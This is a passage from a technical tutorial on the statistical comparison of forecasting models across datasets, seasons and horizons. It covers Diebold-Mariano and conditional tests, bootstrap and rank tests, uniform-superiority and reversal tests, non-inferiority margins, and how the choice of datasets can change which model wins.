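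A forecaster can use this result because today's difference is known before the auction for tomorrow. The regression predicts tomorrow's difference as −0.035 plus 0.3 times today's. Giacomini and White suggest choosing the model with the lower predicted loss, which here means using A unless B was better today by more than about 0.12 euros. If the differences are roughly normal, switching lowers the average loss by about 0.07 euros compared with always using A, which is more than A's average advantage over B.

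A rejection doesn't show which model is better on average. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* gives the two tests' p-values similar interpretations, but in the example this would make a predictable difference look like evidence that A is better overall, even though only 1.56 of the 37 comes from the average.

The result also depends on which variables the test includes. A test that leaves out the wind forecast may miss a difference that depends on wind, while irrelevant variables make the test less sensitive by raising the threshold, which is 18.3 with ten variables.

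In the 2003 working-paper version, Giacomini and White describe their test as comparing forecasting methods rather than models. A method includes the estimation procedure and the length of the data window. A simple, slightly wrong model may forecast better than a correct one with many poorly estimated parameters, and they want the test to favour the simple model in that case. The theory requires a window of limited length, so it doesn't cover studies whose window keeps growing.

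Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, raise a more basic objection by proving that the null hypothesis can't be true when the models are estimated on a rolling window. The working paper helps explain why by showing that, for squared errors, two different forecasts have the same expected loss only if the true expected value lies exactly halfway between them. This would have to hold every day, even though the forecasts change whenever the window moves. Zhu and Timmermann also find that the approach can reject far too often, or too rarely, when used to test average accuracy.

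One particular variable, such as wind, may still not predict the difference, but the test's standard error relies on the stronger hypothesis that nothing predicts it. For a practical decision, how much a switching rule reduces loss on later data is better evidence than the p-value.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

With several datasets, the right standard error depends on whether the conclusion is about those datasets or also about new ones. Someone who trades in 12 particular markets needs to know whether model A will keep its advantage there. The uncertainty comes from the finite test period, so a longer test reduces it. Someone who wants to use the model in a thirteenth market also has to consider that a different 12 markets might have given another result. Testing for more days in the same markets doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

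Suppose that A's advantage averages 0.06 euros across 12 independent markets. Each market's difference has a standard error of 0.05 because the test period is finite, and the true differences vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.2. For these 12 markets, the standard error of the average is 0.05/√12 = 0.014 and the statistic is about −4.2. For markets in general, the standard error also includes the variation between markets, so it rises to √(0.2² + 0.05²)/√12 = 0.060 and the statistic is about −1.0. A was clearly better on average in these markets, but the data don't show that it would be better in others.

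### Resampling the datasets

*fev-bench* uses a paired bootstrap to address the uncertainty about datasets. Shchur and colleagues start with a table of errors that has one row for each of the 100 tasks. They draw 100 rows at random with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. They then calculate the win rate and the skill score of one model against another from the new table. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. A difference counts as significant if the interval excludes 50 percent for the win rate, or zero for the skill score.

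The bootstrap is paired because each row keeps all the models' errors together, so a task's difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. For the same reason, Shchur and colleagues publish intervals only for pairs of models.

On probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2 was significantly better than each of the other models. The next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, had skill scores of 42.6 and 42.2 percent, a difference that was not significant under the bootstrap. Either might come second in a benchmark with a different mix of tasks.

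The number of tasks limits what such a comparison can detect. A win rate of 60 percent on 100 independent tasks has an interval of roughly 50 to 70 percent. With 12 datasets, a model needs at least ten wins for its lead to be significant at the 5 percent level in a simple two-sided test of the win count. Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow in small studies. If a model wins on all three datasets, every resample shows three wins and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, even though three wins out of three can easily be luck.

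The intervals in *fev-bench* describe how the results would vary if the benchmark contained a different mix of similar tasks. They don't describe variation across all forecasting problems, because the tasks weren't drawn at random from them. An analyst who cares only about 12 specific markets should resample weeks instead of markets, keeping all the markets' results for each week together.

### Rank tests

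Many studies of machine-learning methods use two rank tests that Demšar recommended in 2006. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks of $K$ models on $m$ datasets differ more than they would if every order of the models were equally likely on each dataset:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12m}{K(K+1)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar R_i^2-\frac{K(K+1)^2}{4}\right).$$

If it rejects, the Nemenyi test compares the models in pairs. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

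$$CD=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6m}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ increases with the number of models, to keep the chance of any false rejection among all the pairs at 5 percent. Suppose three models have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on 12 datasets. The Friedman statistic is 6.0, just above the threshold of 5.99. The critical difference is 0.96, so the best model is significantly better than the worst, but neither differs significantly from the one in the middle.

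Shchur and colleagues decided against the Nemenyi test because it is often too conservative and doesn't show the size of a difference. With 21 models and 100 tasks, the test separates two models only if their average ranks differ by at least about 3.1 places, the critical difference. The paper's published win rates on probabilistic forecasts imply average ranks of 2.7 for Chronos-2 and 4.3 for TiRex, so the Nemenyi test would miss a difference that the bootstrap clearly detects.

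Part of the reason is that the test corrects for comparing 210 pairs of models. It also assumes that the gap between two models' ranks varies as much on each task as it would if all 21 models were ranked at random, a standard deviation of 8.8 places. The gap between two models that are both usually near the top varies much less. Adding weak models to a study can therefore make it harder to separate the strong ones, which is one reason Benavoli and colleagues object to tests based on average ranks.

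### Panel tests

If all the datasets cover the same dates, an analyst can test the average difference without assuming the datasets are independent. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, average the loss differentials of all the series at each date and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the single series of averages. If a storm affects ten markets on the same day, its effect appears once, in that day's average. The test allows any kind of dependence between the series, as long as the correlation over time is weak. In their simulations, many tests that did not allow for these dependencies rejected true null hypotheses too often, sometimes by a very large margin.

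For the 11 European electricity datasets, this would give one average for each of 1,459 days. An analyst would first divide each market's errors by a fixed scale, and the choice of scale affects the result. The method doesn't suit *fev-bench*, whose datasets cover different dates and have different intervals between observations.

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) compared OECD and International Monetary Fund (IMF) growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The average difference in absolute error was only 0.003, with a test statistic of about 0.1. The financial crisis affected the differences in many countries at once. When such shared shocks matter, adding more years makes the average difference more precise, but adding more countries barely helps.

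The IMF had smaller errors for the G7, a group of large rich economies, and the OECD had smaller errors for the other countries, but a joint test of the two groups found no significant difference. The researchers then used an algorithm to divide the countries into two groups by their loss differentials, the differences between the two forecasters' losses, and the test rejected equal accuracy. This is weak evidence because the test assumes that the groups are known in advance, but the algorithm grouped the countries by which forecaster had done better.

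### How much correlated datasets are worth

The cost of correlation is easy to calculate in a simple case. If $m$ datasets have equally variable loss differences with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is as precise as that of

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent datasets:

| Correlation | 12 datasets are worth | 100 datasets are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
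| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, even a million datasets would be worth only five.

The correlation that matters is between the datasets' loss differences, not between the series themselves. Two markets may have almost identical prices, but if both models miss the same spikes by the same amount, those spikes don't affect the loss difference. But related datasets probably have related differences. Ziel and Weron's 12 datasets include two auctions for Germany and Austria, two Danish zones, and the closely linked markets of Spain and Portugal, so they surely provide less evidence than 12 independent datasets would.

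The bootstrap over tasks and the rank tests both treat datasets as independent, so related datasets make their results look more certain than they are. Other benchmarks commonly reuse a dataset at several horizons, and Shchur and colleagues reduce the problem by avoiding this. An analyst can also resample whole groups of related datasets, for example by always drawing the two Danish zones together, but this may leave very few groups.

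### Significant but small, or large but uncertain

A significant difference can be too small to matter, especially between two versions of the same model, whose errors are so similar that the difference between them hardly varies. If the daily difference averages 0.01 euros with a standard deviation of 0.1, 400 independent days give a statistic of 2, which is significant. But if the MAE is 5 euros, the better version reduces it by only 0.2 percent. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* notes that a slightly better forecast may not justify the extra computing it needs, and that a model which takes more than half an hour or an hour to re-estimate is unlikely to suit daily use.

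A difference that is not significant may still be real. If A's true advantage were 0.05 euros, as in the first example with correlated days, a test on 400 days would detect it only about 17 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.15 to 0.05 euros, so with an MAE of 5 euros, A could be up to 3 percent better or B up to 1 percent better. The test period was too short to tell whether the models differ in accuracy.

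An analyst can claim practical equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the chosen margin. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, which is the same as using a 90 percent interval. With a margin of 0.1 euros, 400 days are not enough, because the 90 percent interval reaches −0.13. If the average and the correlations stayed the same over 1,600 days, the interval would run from −0.09 to −0.01, entirely inside the margin. The Diebold-Mariano statistic would then be −1.98, so the analyst could conclude from the same data both that A is more accurate and that its advantage is too small to matter.

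## Testing whether a model is better everywhere

The claim that one model is better on every dataset or in every season needs a test of its own. Suppose the results fall into $C$ cells, and let $\mu_c$ be model B's expected loss minus model A's in cell $c$, so that positive values now favour A. The two kinds of superiority are

$$\text{average: }\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,\mu_c>0,\qquad\qquad \text{uniform: }\min_c \mu_c>0,$$

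where the weights $w_c$ add up to one. The null hypothesis for uniform superiority is that A is no better than B in at least one cell.

Quaedvlieg, who defined both concepts for forecast horizons, also proposed a test for each. The average test takes the weighted mean of the loss differentials at each date and runs a Diebold-Mariano test on the resulting series. The uniform test computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic for each cell and keeps the smallest. Suppose A and B have these results over four seasons:

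| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of A (euros) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Statistic | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

With equal weights, A's average advantage is about 0.22 euros. If the seasons are independent, the standard error of this average is 0.05 and the statistic is 4.35, which is strong evidence of average superiority. Summer has the smallest statistic, 0.4. If A had no advantage in summer, it would still get a statistic at least that high 34 percent of the time, so the data don't support uniform superiority.

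Quaedvlieg takes the minimum of the statistics rather than of the raw differences because this requires only the variance in each cell, not the covariance between every pair of cells. The statistics also have no units, so the uniform test works on datasets with different scales, while the average test requires putting them on a common scale first.

### Critical values for the uniform test

Quaedvlieg's method for setting the threshold for the smallest statistic has a serious flaw. He centres the differentials in every cell at zero, resamples blocks of dates, and finds the value that the smallest statistic exceeds in 5 percent of the resamples. The smallest of several noisy statistics is usually low, so this threshold is well below 1.645, the usual one for a one-sided test. For four independent seasons it is about 0.07, so the 0.4 in the example would pass easily, with a p-value of 0.014.

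When there are many cells, the threshold is often negative, so a model can lose a cell in the sample and still pass as uniformly superior. It passes even though the lost cell is evidence, if only weak evidence, against uniform superiority.

Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, trace the mistake to centring every cell at zero, which assumes that the models are equally good everywhere. (The paper published from this work appeared in 2026 in the same journal as Quaedvlieg's.) But the null hypothesis also covers the case where A is far better in three seasons and no better in summer. The smallest statistic is then almost always the one for summer, which follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds the threshold of 0.07 in 47 percent of samples. The test therefore wrongly rejects the null hypothesis nearly half of the time,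 although it should do so at most 5 percent of the time. With 12 independent datasets, the threshold falls to −0.77 and the error rate can reach 78 percent.

The remedy is to compare the smallest statistic with the ordinary threshold of 1.645. If A is no better than B in some cell, the statistic for that cell exceeds 1.645 at most 5 percent of the time in large samples. The smallest statistic can't exceed 1.645 unless that one does, so the test's error rate is also at most 5 percent, however the cells are correlated. In practice, A must be significantly better in every cell by an ordinary one-sided test, and the analyst doesn't need a bootstrap or a correction for the number of cells.

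Monschang and colleagues measured the error rates of both tests by simulating 1,000 loss differentials at each of ten correlated horizons. The corrected test had an error rate of 5 percent when the models were equally good at one horizon and one model was clearly better at the other nine. Its error rate fell as the number of horizons with equal losses grew. The bootstrap version had the right error rate only when the models were equally good at all ten horizons, and the rate rose steeply as the number of horizons at which one model was better increased.

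Quaedvlieg's own simulations already showed a sign of the problem. He confirmed a 5 percent error rate using models that were equally accurate at every horizon. But when the supposedly superior model was worse at the first horizon, it still passed the test for uniform superiority in up to 20 percent of samples.

The correction also changes Quaedvlieg's empirical results. He compared iterated forecasts, which apply a one-month model repeatedly, with direct forecasts, which use a separate model for each horizon, on 170 monthly American economic series up to 24 months ahead. For horizons of 2 to 24 months, he found the iterated forecasts uniformly superior in about 20 percent of the series and superior on average in 50 to 70 percent. Monschang and colleagues re-examined the four series he had discussed in detail. For an interest rate and a ratio for manufacturing and trade, he had found the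 iterated forecasts uniformly superior whatever the longest horizon compared. With the correct threshold, the result was significant only when the comparison stopped at two months. For a bond yield, where he had favoured the direct forecasts, nothing remained significant. For employment, he had counted a negative minimum as support for the iterated forecasts, although it means they did worse at one or more horizons.

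Software such as the R package forecastdom still uses the old thresholds. Its documentation applies the uniform test to example data with 20 horizons, where the smallest statistic is 0.08. The bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.024, while the normal distribution gives 0.47. The documented null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as good as the competitor at every horizon. The bootstrap is valid for testing that hypothesis, but rejecting it shows only that the competitor is better at one or more horizons.

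### From horizons to datasets, seasons and hours

The theory applies most easily to hours of the day, because each day gives one difference for every hour, just as each date gives one for every horizon. It also applies to datasets that cover the same dates. If the dates differ, the uniform test still works, because its proof doesn't depend on how the cells are related. The average test no longer has a single series to use, so the analyst has to combine separate estimates. If the datasets are independent, the weighted average of these estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{\sum_c w_c^2\,\mathrm{se}_c^2}$.

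Testing within a season needs more care. When estimating correlations over time, the analyst shouldn't treat the last day of February and the following first of December as one day apart just because they are adjacent in a list of winter days. A four-year test contains only four winters, so if A's advantage depends on whether a winter is mild, the effective number of independent observations is closer to four than to 360.

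Every cell must also meet the assumptions of the Diebold-Mariano test, because one faulty standard error can determine the minimum. Coroneo and Iacone found a correlation of 0.85 between neighbouring loss differentials in one of their comparisons of one-step-ahead inflation forecasts. If the correlation decays geometrically at longer lags, 100 such observations estimate the mean only as precisely as eight independent ones. A critical value from the normal distribution is unreliable with so little information.

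If model A is better in the first half of the test period and model B in the second, the average difference between them in that cell may be zero. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, which computes the statistic over shorter stretches of the test period and uses higher critical values because it tests repeatedly. It is better than a test on the whole period at detecting temporary differences, but worse at detecting constant ones.

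Quaedvlieg's theory covers models estimated only once or on a rolling window like Ziel and Weron's. Like Giacomini and White's theory, it excludes expanding estimation windows.

For more than two models, Quaedvlieg extends his tests to a model confidence set, which removes models until there is no statistically significant difference among the rest. The uniform version uses the same bootstrap thresholds, so it needs correcting too. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (Bauer and Kazak, 2025) proposes a set that can differ between economic regimes, which suits a user who can switch models.

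### Why uniform superiority is hard to show

Suppose A really is better on 12 independent datasets, and that the test on each has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The chance that all 12 tests succeed is $0.8^{12}$, or about 7 percent. For four seasons it is 41 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of success on all 12 datasets, each test needs a power of 98 percent. A's advantage on each dataset would then have to be 3.73 standard errors instead of 2.49, which takes a test period about 2.3 times as long. (Positive correlation between the datasets raises the chance of joint success, because the tests then tend to succeed or fail together.)

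Dividing the data into more cells makes the claim that a model is better everywhere stronger but harder to prove. A study that splits each of its 12 datasets into four seasons and 24 hours has 1,152 cells, and even a much better model is unlikely to be significantly better in all of them. An analyst should therefore test the coarsest set of cells that matters to the user.

Monschang and colleagues suggest a weaker concept, majorized superiority, which still requires no weights. It compares running totals of each model's expected losses, added one at a time from smallest to largest. A is superior if its running total is never higher than B's and is lower at least once. In the earlier example with three datasets, A's losses of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.6 give running totals of 4.0, 9.0 and 15.6, against 4.6, 10.2 and 16.2 for B. If these were the expected losses, A would have majorized superiority without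 being better on every dataset. But sorting discards which dataset each loss came from, so the result doesn't help a trader who deals only in the market where B is better. The 2023 paper leaves a formal test to future research.

Failing to show that a model is better everywhere is not evidence that it is worse somewhere. In the seasonal example, A's estimated advantage in summer is still positive, with a 95 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.24 euros. The results also don't show that A's advantage in summer differs from its advantage in the other seasons. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* similarly warns medical researchers that finding a treatment significantly better in one group of patients but not in another doesn't establish that its effect differs between them.

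A direct check tests whether the advantage is the same in all cells. With equal standard errors, the sum of squared deviations of the four statistics from their average is 4.33. If the advantages are equal, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of 0.23. The data are compatible with an advantage of about 0.22 euros in every season.

### Tests for a reversal

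Medical statisticians call it a qualitative interaction when one treatment is better for some patients and worse for others. Gail and Simon published the standard test in 1985. The null hypothesis is that no reversal exists, so the true differences are either all at least zero or all at most zero. The test adds up the squared statistics of the cells that favour A, does the same for those that favour B, and takes the smaller sum:

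$$Q=\min\left(\sum_{\bar d_c>0}\frac{\bar d_c^{\,2}}{\mathrm{se}_c^2},\ \sum_{\bar d_c<0}\frac{\bar d_c^{\,2}}{\mathrm{se}_c^2}\right).$$

A large $Q$ means that both models have strong wins. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives the p-value as a weighted average of chi-squared probabilities:

$$p=\sum_{h=1}^{C-1}\binom{C-1}{h}\frac{1}{2^{\,C-1}}\,P(\chi^2_h>Q).$$

If the summer statistic were −0.4 instead of 0.4, $Q$ would be 0.16 and the p-value 0.73. If only one of the four seasons favours B, its statistic must be below about −2.33 to establish a reversal at the 5 percent level. Hudson and Shojaie (2020) explain in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* that, with only two cells, the test rejects when each model is significantly better in one of them.

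The result can depend on how the analyst measures the difference. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) gives figures from Gail and Simon's paper for four groups of patients. The formula gives a p-value of 0.088 when the measure is the share of patients free of disease after three years, and 0.030 when it is relative hazard, which compares the rates at which patients relapse or die. In forecasting, changing from MAE to RMSE could also change the result.

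The test assumes independent cells, so it suits seasons better than hours of the same day. For correlated cells, a simple alternative is to divide the 5 percent level by the number of cells and require each model to be significantly better in at least one cell. With 24 hourly cells, one statistic must then be above 2.87 and another below −2.87.

Reversals are hard to detect because usually only a few cells go against the overall result. Boos and colleagues consider a ten-hospital trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect. If the true effect in two of the hospitals is as large as the average but in the opposite direction, the Gail-Simon test detects the reversal at most 35 percent of the time. If there is only one such hospital, the test detects it at most 22 percent of the time.

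They also simulated six patterns with real reversals. In one of them, a standard test detected the average effect in 94 percent of trials, but the Gail-Simon test detected the reversal in only 4 percent. The Gail-Simon test did well only when effects were large in both directions. Many forecast comparisons will therefore end without proof either that one model is better everywhere or that the better model changes between datasets. Such results should be reported as undecided.

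### Counting and naming the datasets

If A is not demonstrably better on all the datasets, an analyst can still ask how many it is better on. Counting the datasets with a p-value below 0.05 exaggerates the number. If two models are equally good on 100 independent datasets, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 99.4 percent.

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a method that gives a lower bound on the number of datasets where A is better. Sort the $N$ one-sided p-values from smallest to largest. To test whether A is better on at least $u$ datasets, take the $u$-th smallest and multiply it by the number of p-values from that position onwards:

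$$p^{\,u/N}=(N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}.$$

Testing starts at $u=1$ and continues upward until a result exceeds 0.05. The bound is the last $u$ whose result does not exceed 0.05. For $u=N$, the formula gives the largest p-value, so this step is the corrected uniform test.

In the seasonal example, the sorted p-values are 0.0013, 0.0026, 0.0062 and 0.34. The adjusted values are 0.005, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.34, so A is better in at least three of the four seasons. To identify these seasons, Holm's procedure compares the sorted p-values with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It confirms that A is better in spring, autumn and winter.

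Both procedures work whether or not the datasets are independent. Dror and colleagues also describe a more powerful version based on Fisher's method of combining p-values, but it requires independent datasets. In a simulation with 100 partly correlated datasets and no real differences, the Fisher version produced at least one false win in 23 percent of runs, the formula above in 5 percent, and plain counting in 94 percent.

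They applied the methods to programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, tested on seven kinds of text. One program, Mate, was more accurate than SpaCy by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, and the largest of the seven p-values was 0.0009, so Mate was uniformly superior to SpaCy on these texts. Mate also beat a third program, Redshift, on all seven, but by only 0.4 to 1.0 points. The largest p-value was 0.17, and the formula above gives just one confirmed win.

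The p-values must all test for an advantage of the same model. Another comparison in the paper covers two programs, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, that label the words of 23 languages as nouns, verbs and so on. The paper reports that Holm's procedure identifies six languages, but the accuracies it lists show that MIMICK was better on Hungarian, Chinese and Czech, while CHAR→TAG was better on Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. All six p-values would still pass Holm's procedure if doubled to allow for wins in either direction. The results are therefore strong evidence that each program is better on some languages, not that MIMICK is better on all six.

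### How much the true difference varies

Tests for a reversal give a yes-or-no answer, but a user may want to know how often B is likely to be better. Medical researchers face a similar question when they combine several trials of a treatment. In a random-effects model, the observed difference on dataset $c$ is

$$\bar d_c=\mu_c+\varepsilon_c,\qquad \mu_c\sim N(\mu,\tau^2),$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the chance error from the finite test period and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true differences. If the standard errors are about equal, the analyst can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed differences.

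In the earlier example of 12 markets, A's average advantage was 0.06 euros, each market's difference had a standard error of 0.05, and $\tau$ was 0.2. An analyst would get this $\tau$ if the observed differences had a standard deviation of 0.206, because 0.206² − 0.05² ≈ 0.2². About 94 percent of their variance, a share meta-analysts call $I^2$, would then come from real differences between markets. Under the normal model, A is better in about 62 percent of markets and B in the other 38 percent.

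Boos and colleagues propose dividing $\tau$ by the size of the average effect and treating variation as important if a lower confidence limit for this ratio exceeds 0.5. At a ratio of 0.5, about 2 percent of the true effects have the opposite sign to the average, and at a ratio of 1, about 16 percent do. In the 12 markets the ratio is 3.3. In Boos and colleagues' simulations, this criterion detected important variation more often than the tests for reversal did. It can also flag variation in size alone, when no effect changes direction.

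A prediction interval shows what to expect in a new market. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula,

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{C-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $t_{C-2}$ is the critical value of a t distribution with $C-2$ degrees of freedom. In the example, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.40 to 0.52 euros. The confidence interval for the average is much narrower because it describes the typical market, not the next one.

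The formula assumes that the new market is similar to the old ones and that the true differences follow a normal distribution. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. They found that with few studies, a method can cover 95 percent of the true effects on average, yet most of its intervals may cover nearly all of them while a few cover far too little. They also caution that an estimate of zero for $\tau$ probably means the method has missed some variation. With 12 datasets, the 38 percent in the example is a rough guide at best.

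If the true differences follow a normal distribution, B is better in some markets no matter how large A's average advantage is. A can then be better on every dataset only within a specific list, such as the 12 datasets in the study.

### Nowhere worse by more than a margin

A user can often accept a model that is slightly worse in a few cells. An analyst can therefore choose a margin $\delta$ and try to show that A is nowhere worse than B by more than $\delta$. The test adds the margin to each difference before dividing by the standard error:

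$$\min_c\frac{\bar d_c+\delta}{\mathrm{se}_c}>1.645.$$

This is half of a test of practical equivalence, since it limits how much worse A can be but not how much better. Medical researchers call it a non-inferiority test. Phillips gives the example of a trial that compared doxycycline with a standard steroid for a rare skin disease. Doxycycline was likely to be less effective but much safer, so doctors needed to know whether it was effective enough. Similarly, when a forecasting model is cheaper to run than its rival, users need to know whether it is accurate enough.

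In the seasonal example, a margin of 0.15 euros raises the summer statistic from 0.4 to 1.9, so A passes. A margin of 0.10 euros raises it only to 1.4, so A fails. The analyst can also report the one-sided 95 percent lower limit for each season and take the lowest, which is 0.04 − 1.645 × 0.10 ≈ −0.12 euros for summer. This is a valid limit for A's worst season without any correction for the number of seasons, by the same reasoning as for the uniform test. Readers can compare it with the largest loss they would accept.

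A modest margin makes it much more likely that every test succeeds. With 12 datasets and 80 percent power on each, a margin of 1.25 standard errors raises that chance from 7 to about 80 percent. But a margin measured in standard errors has no practical meaning, so the analyst should set it in euros or as a percentage of the error. For a margin of 2 percent, the loss differential becomes 1.02 times B's loss, minus A's loss, and the ordinary test applies without further adjustment.

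Passing the margin test doesn't show that A is the better model, because two equally good models can each pass it against the other. The analyst can also test whether A is better on average. Both tests can use the 5 percent level without a correction for multiple testing, because A must pass both. In the seasonal example, A is better on average by about 0.22 euros and, at the 95 percent level, worse by no more than 0.12 euros in any season.

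## How the choice of datasets changes the winner

The choice of datasets can change the winner when each model is better on some of them, but not when one model is better on all of them. In the earlier example with three datasets, model A won under equal weights but only tied with model B once dataset 3 had half the weight. Adding a near-copy of dataset 3 has the same effect, and adding a second makes B the winner. Skill scores, win rates and the m.p.d.f.b. have the same weakness because they are also averages over datasets.

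### How far selection can go

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much choosing the datasets helps someone who wants a particular model to win. They compared 13 models, seven classical methods and six neural networks, on 13 datasets by their count (their table lists 14). They ranked the models by SMAPE on subsets of every size and looked for the subsets where each model ranked highest. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a researcher could present a model as the best if it comes first in even one of them.

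With four datasets, a typical number for a published study, six of the 13 models (46 percent) could be presented as the best, depending on which datasets were chosen, and ten (77 percent) could be placed in the top three. With three datasets, seven models could be presented as the best and twelve could be placed in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong best model by about 40 percent, but ten models could still be placed in the top three.

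Two neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. A selection of up to five datasets could make Informer look like the best model, and a selection of up to six could do the same for TCN. On those subsets they ranked ahead of NHITS, which tied with the classical method ETS for the best median rank over all the datasets.

These percentages show what authors could report by selecting datasets, not how often they do so. A model that wins in one of the 715 subsets counts the same as a model that wins in 400. The percentages therefore don't give the chance that an honest study with four datasets names the wrong winner. Estimating that chance would require drawing subsets at random and counting the errors. Roque and colleagues define cherry-picking as either deliberate or random, which blurs this distinction. Their full list of datasets is also a selection,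 since eight of the 14 in the table come from three collections.

Even a useless method can look good if there are enough datasets to choose from. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) give an example in *The UCR Time Series Archive* from classification, where a program assigns each series to a category. They deleted the first quarter of every series, then applied a standard method. This lowered the error rate on all 20 datasets they had picked. On the archive's full list of 85, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. They counted only improvements of at least one percentage point as wins here, and one of the 20 fell short. They note that an outsider can't tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

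Researchers can favour a method through their choice of datasets without intending to. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival on 18 datasets in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*. They varied the datasets, the accuracy measure, the treatment of failed runs and the method of averaging, which gave 288 combinations. Each combination used either all 18 datasets or one of eight subgroups, such as those with many patients. Eight methods came first in at least one combination, and four others came as high as second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, came as high as third.

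They then imitated a researcher who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option most helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank, and 11 needed no more than two changes. The accuracy measure and the datasets had the most influence. Many of the options would look reasonable in a published paper, so a researcher could do this without feeling dishonest.

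A small set of datasets can still be a good one if nobody chooses it by its results. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected datasets by their characteristics alone. One of their methods clusters the datasets and takes the one nearest each cluster's centre. On 112 classification datasets, their best method needed only five to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112. On 30 recommender-system datasets, however, careful selection was hardly better than random.

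A correlation of 0.95 between two rankings doesn't guarantee that the same model comes first in both. If first swapped with second, third with fourth and so on down a ranking of 13 models, the correlation would still be 0.97. Shchur and colleagues publish a 20-task version of *fev-bench* for quick tests, and its overall ranking is close to that of the full benchmark. Chronos-2 has the highest skill score for point forecasts on both. But TabPFN-TS is fourth on the full benchmark, 0.4 points behind TimesFM-2.5, and second on the short version, five points ahead of TimesFM-2.5.

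### Leaving datasets out

The simplest check is to remove one dataset at a time and recompute the result. Let $d_j$ be model A's advantage on dataset $j$, on a common scale, and $\bar d$ its average over $m$ datasets. Without dataset $k$, the average is

$$\bar d_{-k}=\frac{m\bar d-d_k}{m-1}.$$

If model A leads model B on average, removing one dataset puts B ahead only when A's lead on that dataset is larger than the sum of its leads across all the datasets, where A's lead is negative if B does better. For example, if A leads by an average of 0.5 percent on 12 datasets, the sum is 6 percent. If A leads by 8 percent on one of them, removing it puts B ahead by an average of about 0.2 percent on the other 11.

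Leaving out one dataset at a time can miss the combined effect of related datasets. Suppose that two closely linked markets each contribute 4.5 percent to A's total lead of 6. A stays ahead if either market is removed, but B leads by 0.3 percent on average if both are. An analyst should therefore also leave out whole groups, such as all the datasets from one country or one collection.

It also helps to report how many datasets must be removed before the winner changes. If model A leads model B, the analyst removes datasets one at a time, starting with the one where A's advantage is largest, until A no longer leads. If removing one of 12 datasets is enough, the result depends on that dataset. If it takes five, a critic would have to object to nearly half of the datasets to overturn the result.

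### Equal weight for each group

A benchmark may contain many datasets of one kind because they were easy to find. To stop that kind from dominating, an analyst can give each group the same total weight. With $G$ groups, and $n_g$ datasets in group $g$, each dataset in that group gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{G\,n_g}.$$

Shchur and colleagues tried this on *fev-bench*, first with its seven domains and then with six groups based on the interval between observations. Energy has 26 of the 100 tasks and nature has five. With equal weight per domain, each of these domains gets about 14 percent of the total, so a nature task counts about five times as much as an energy task. With equal weight per frequency group, the share of monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks rises from 17 to 33 percent. The table gives some of the skill scores for probabilistic forecasts:

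| Model | Equal weight per task | Equal weight per domain | Equal weight per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 45.3% | 44.1% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 41.7% | 40.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 41.3% | 39.0% |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 40.8% | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| CatBoost | 23.0% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 21.5% | 23.2% |

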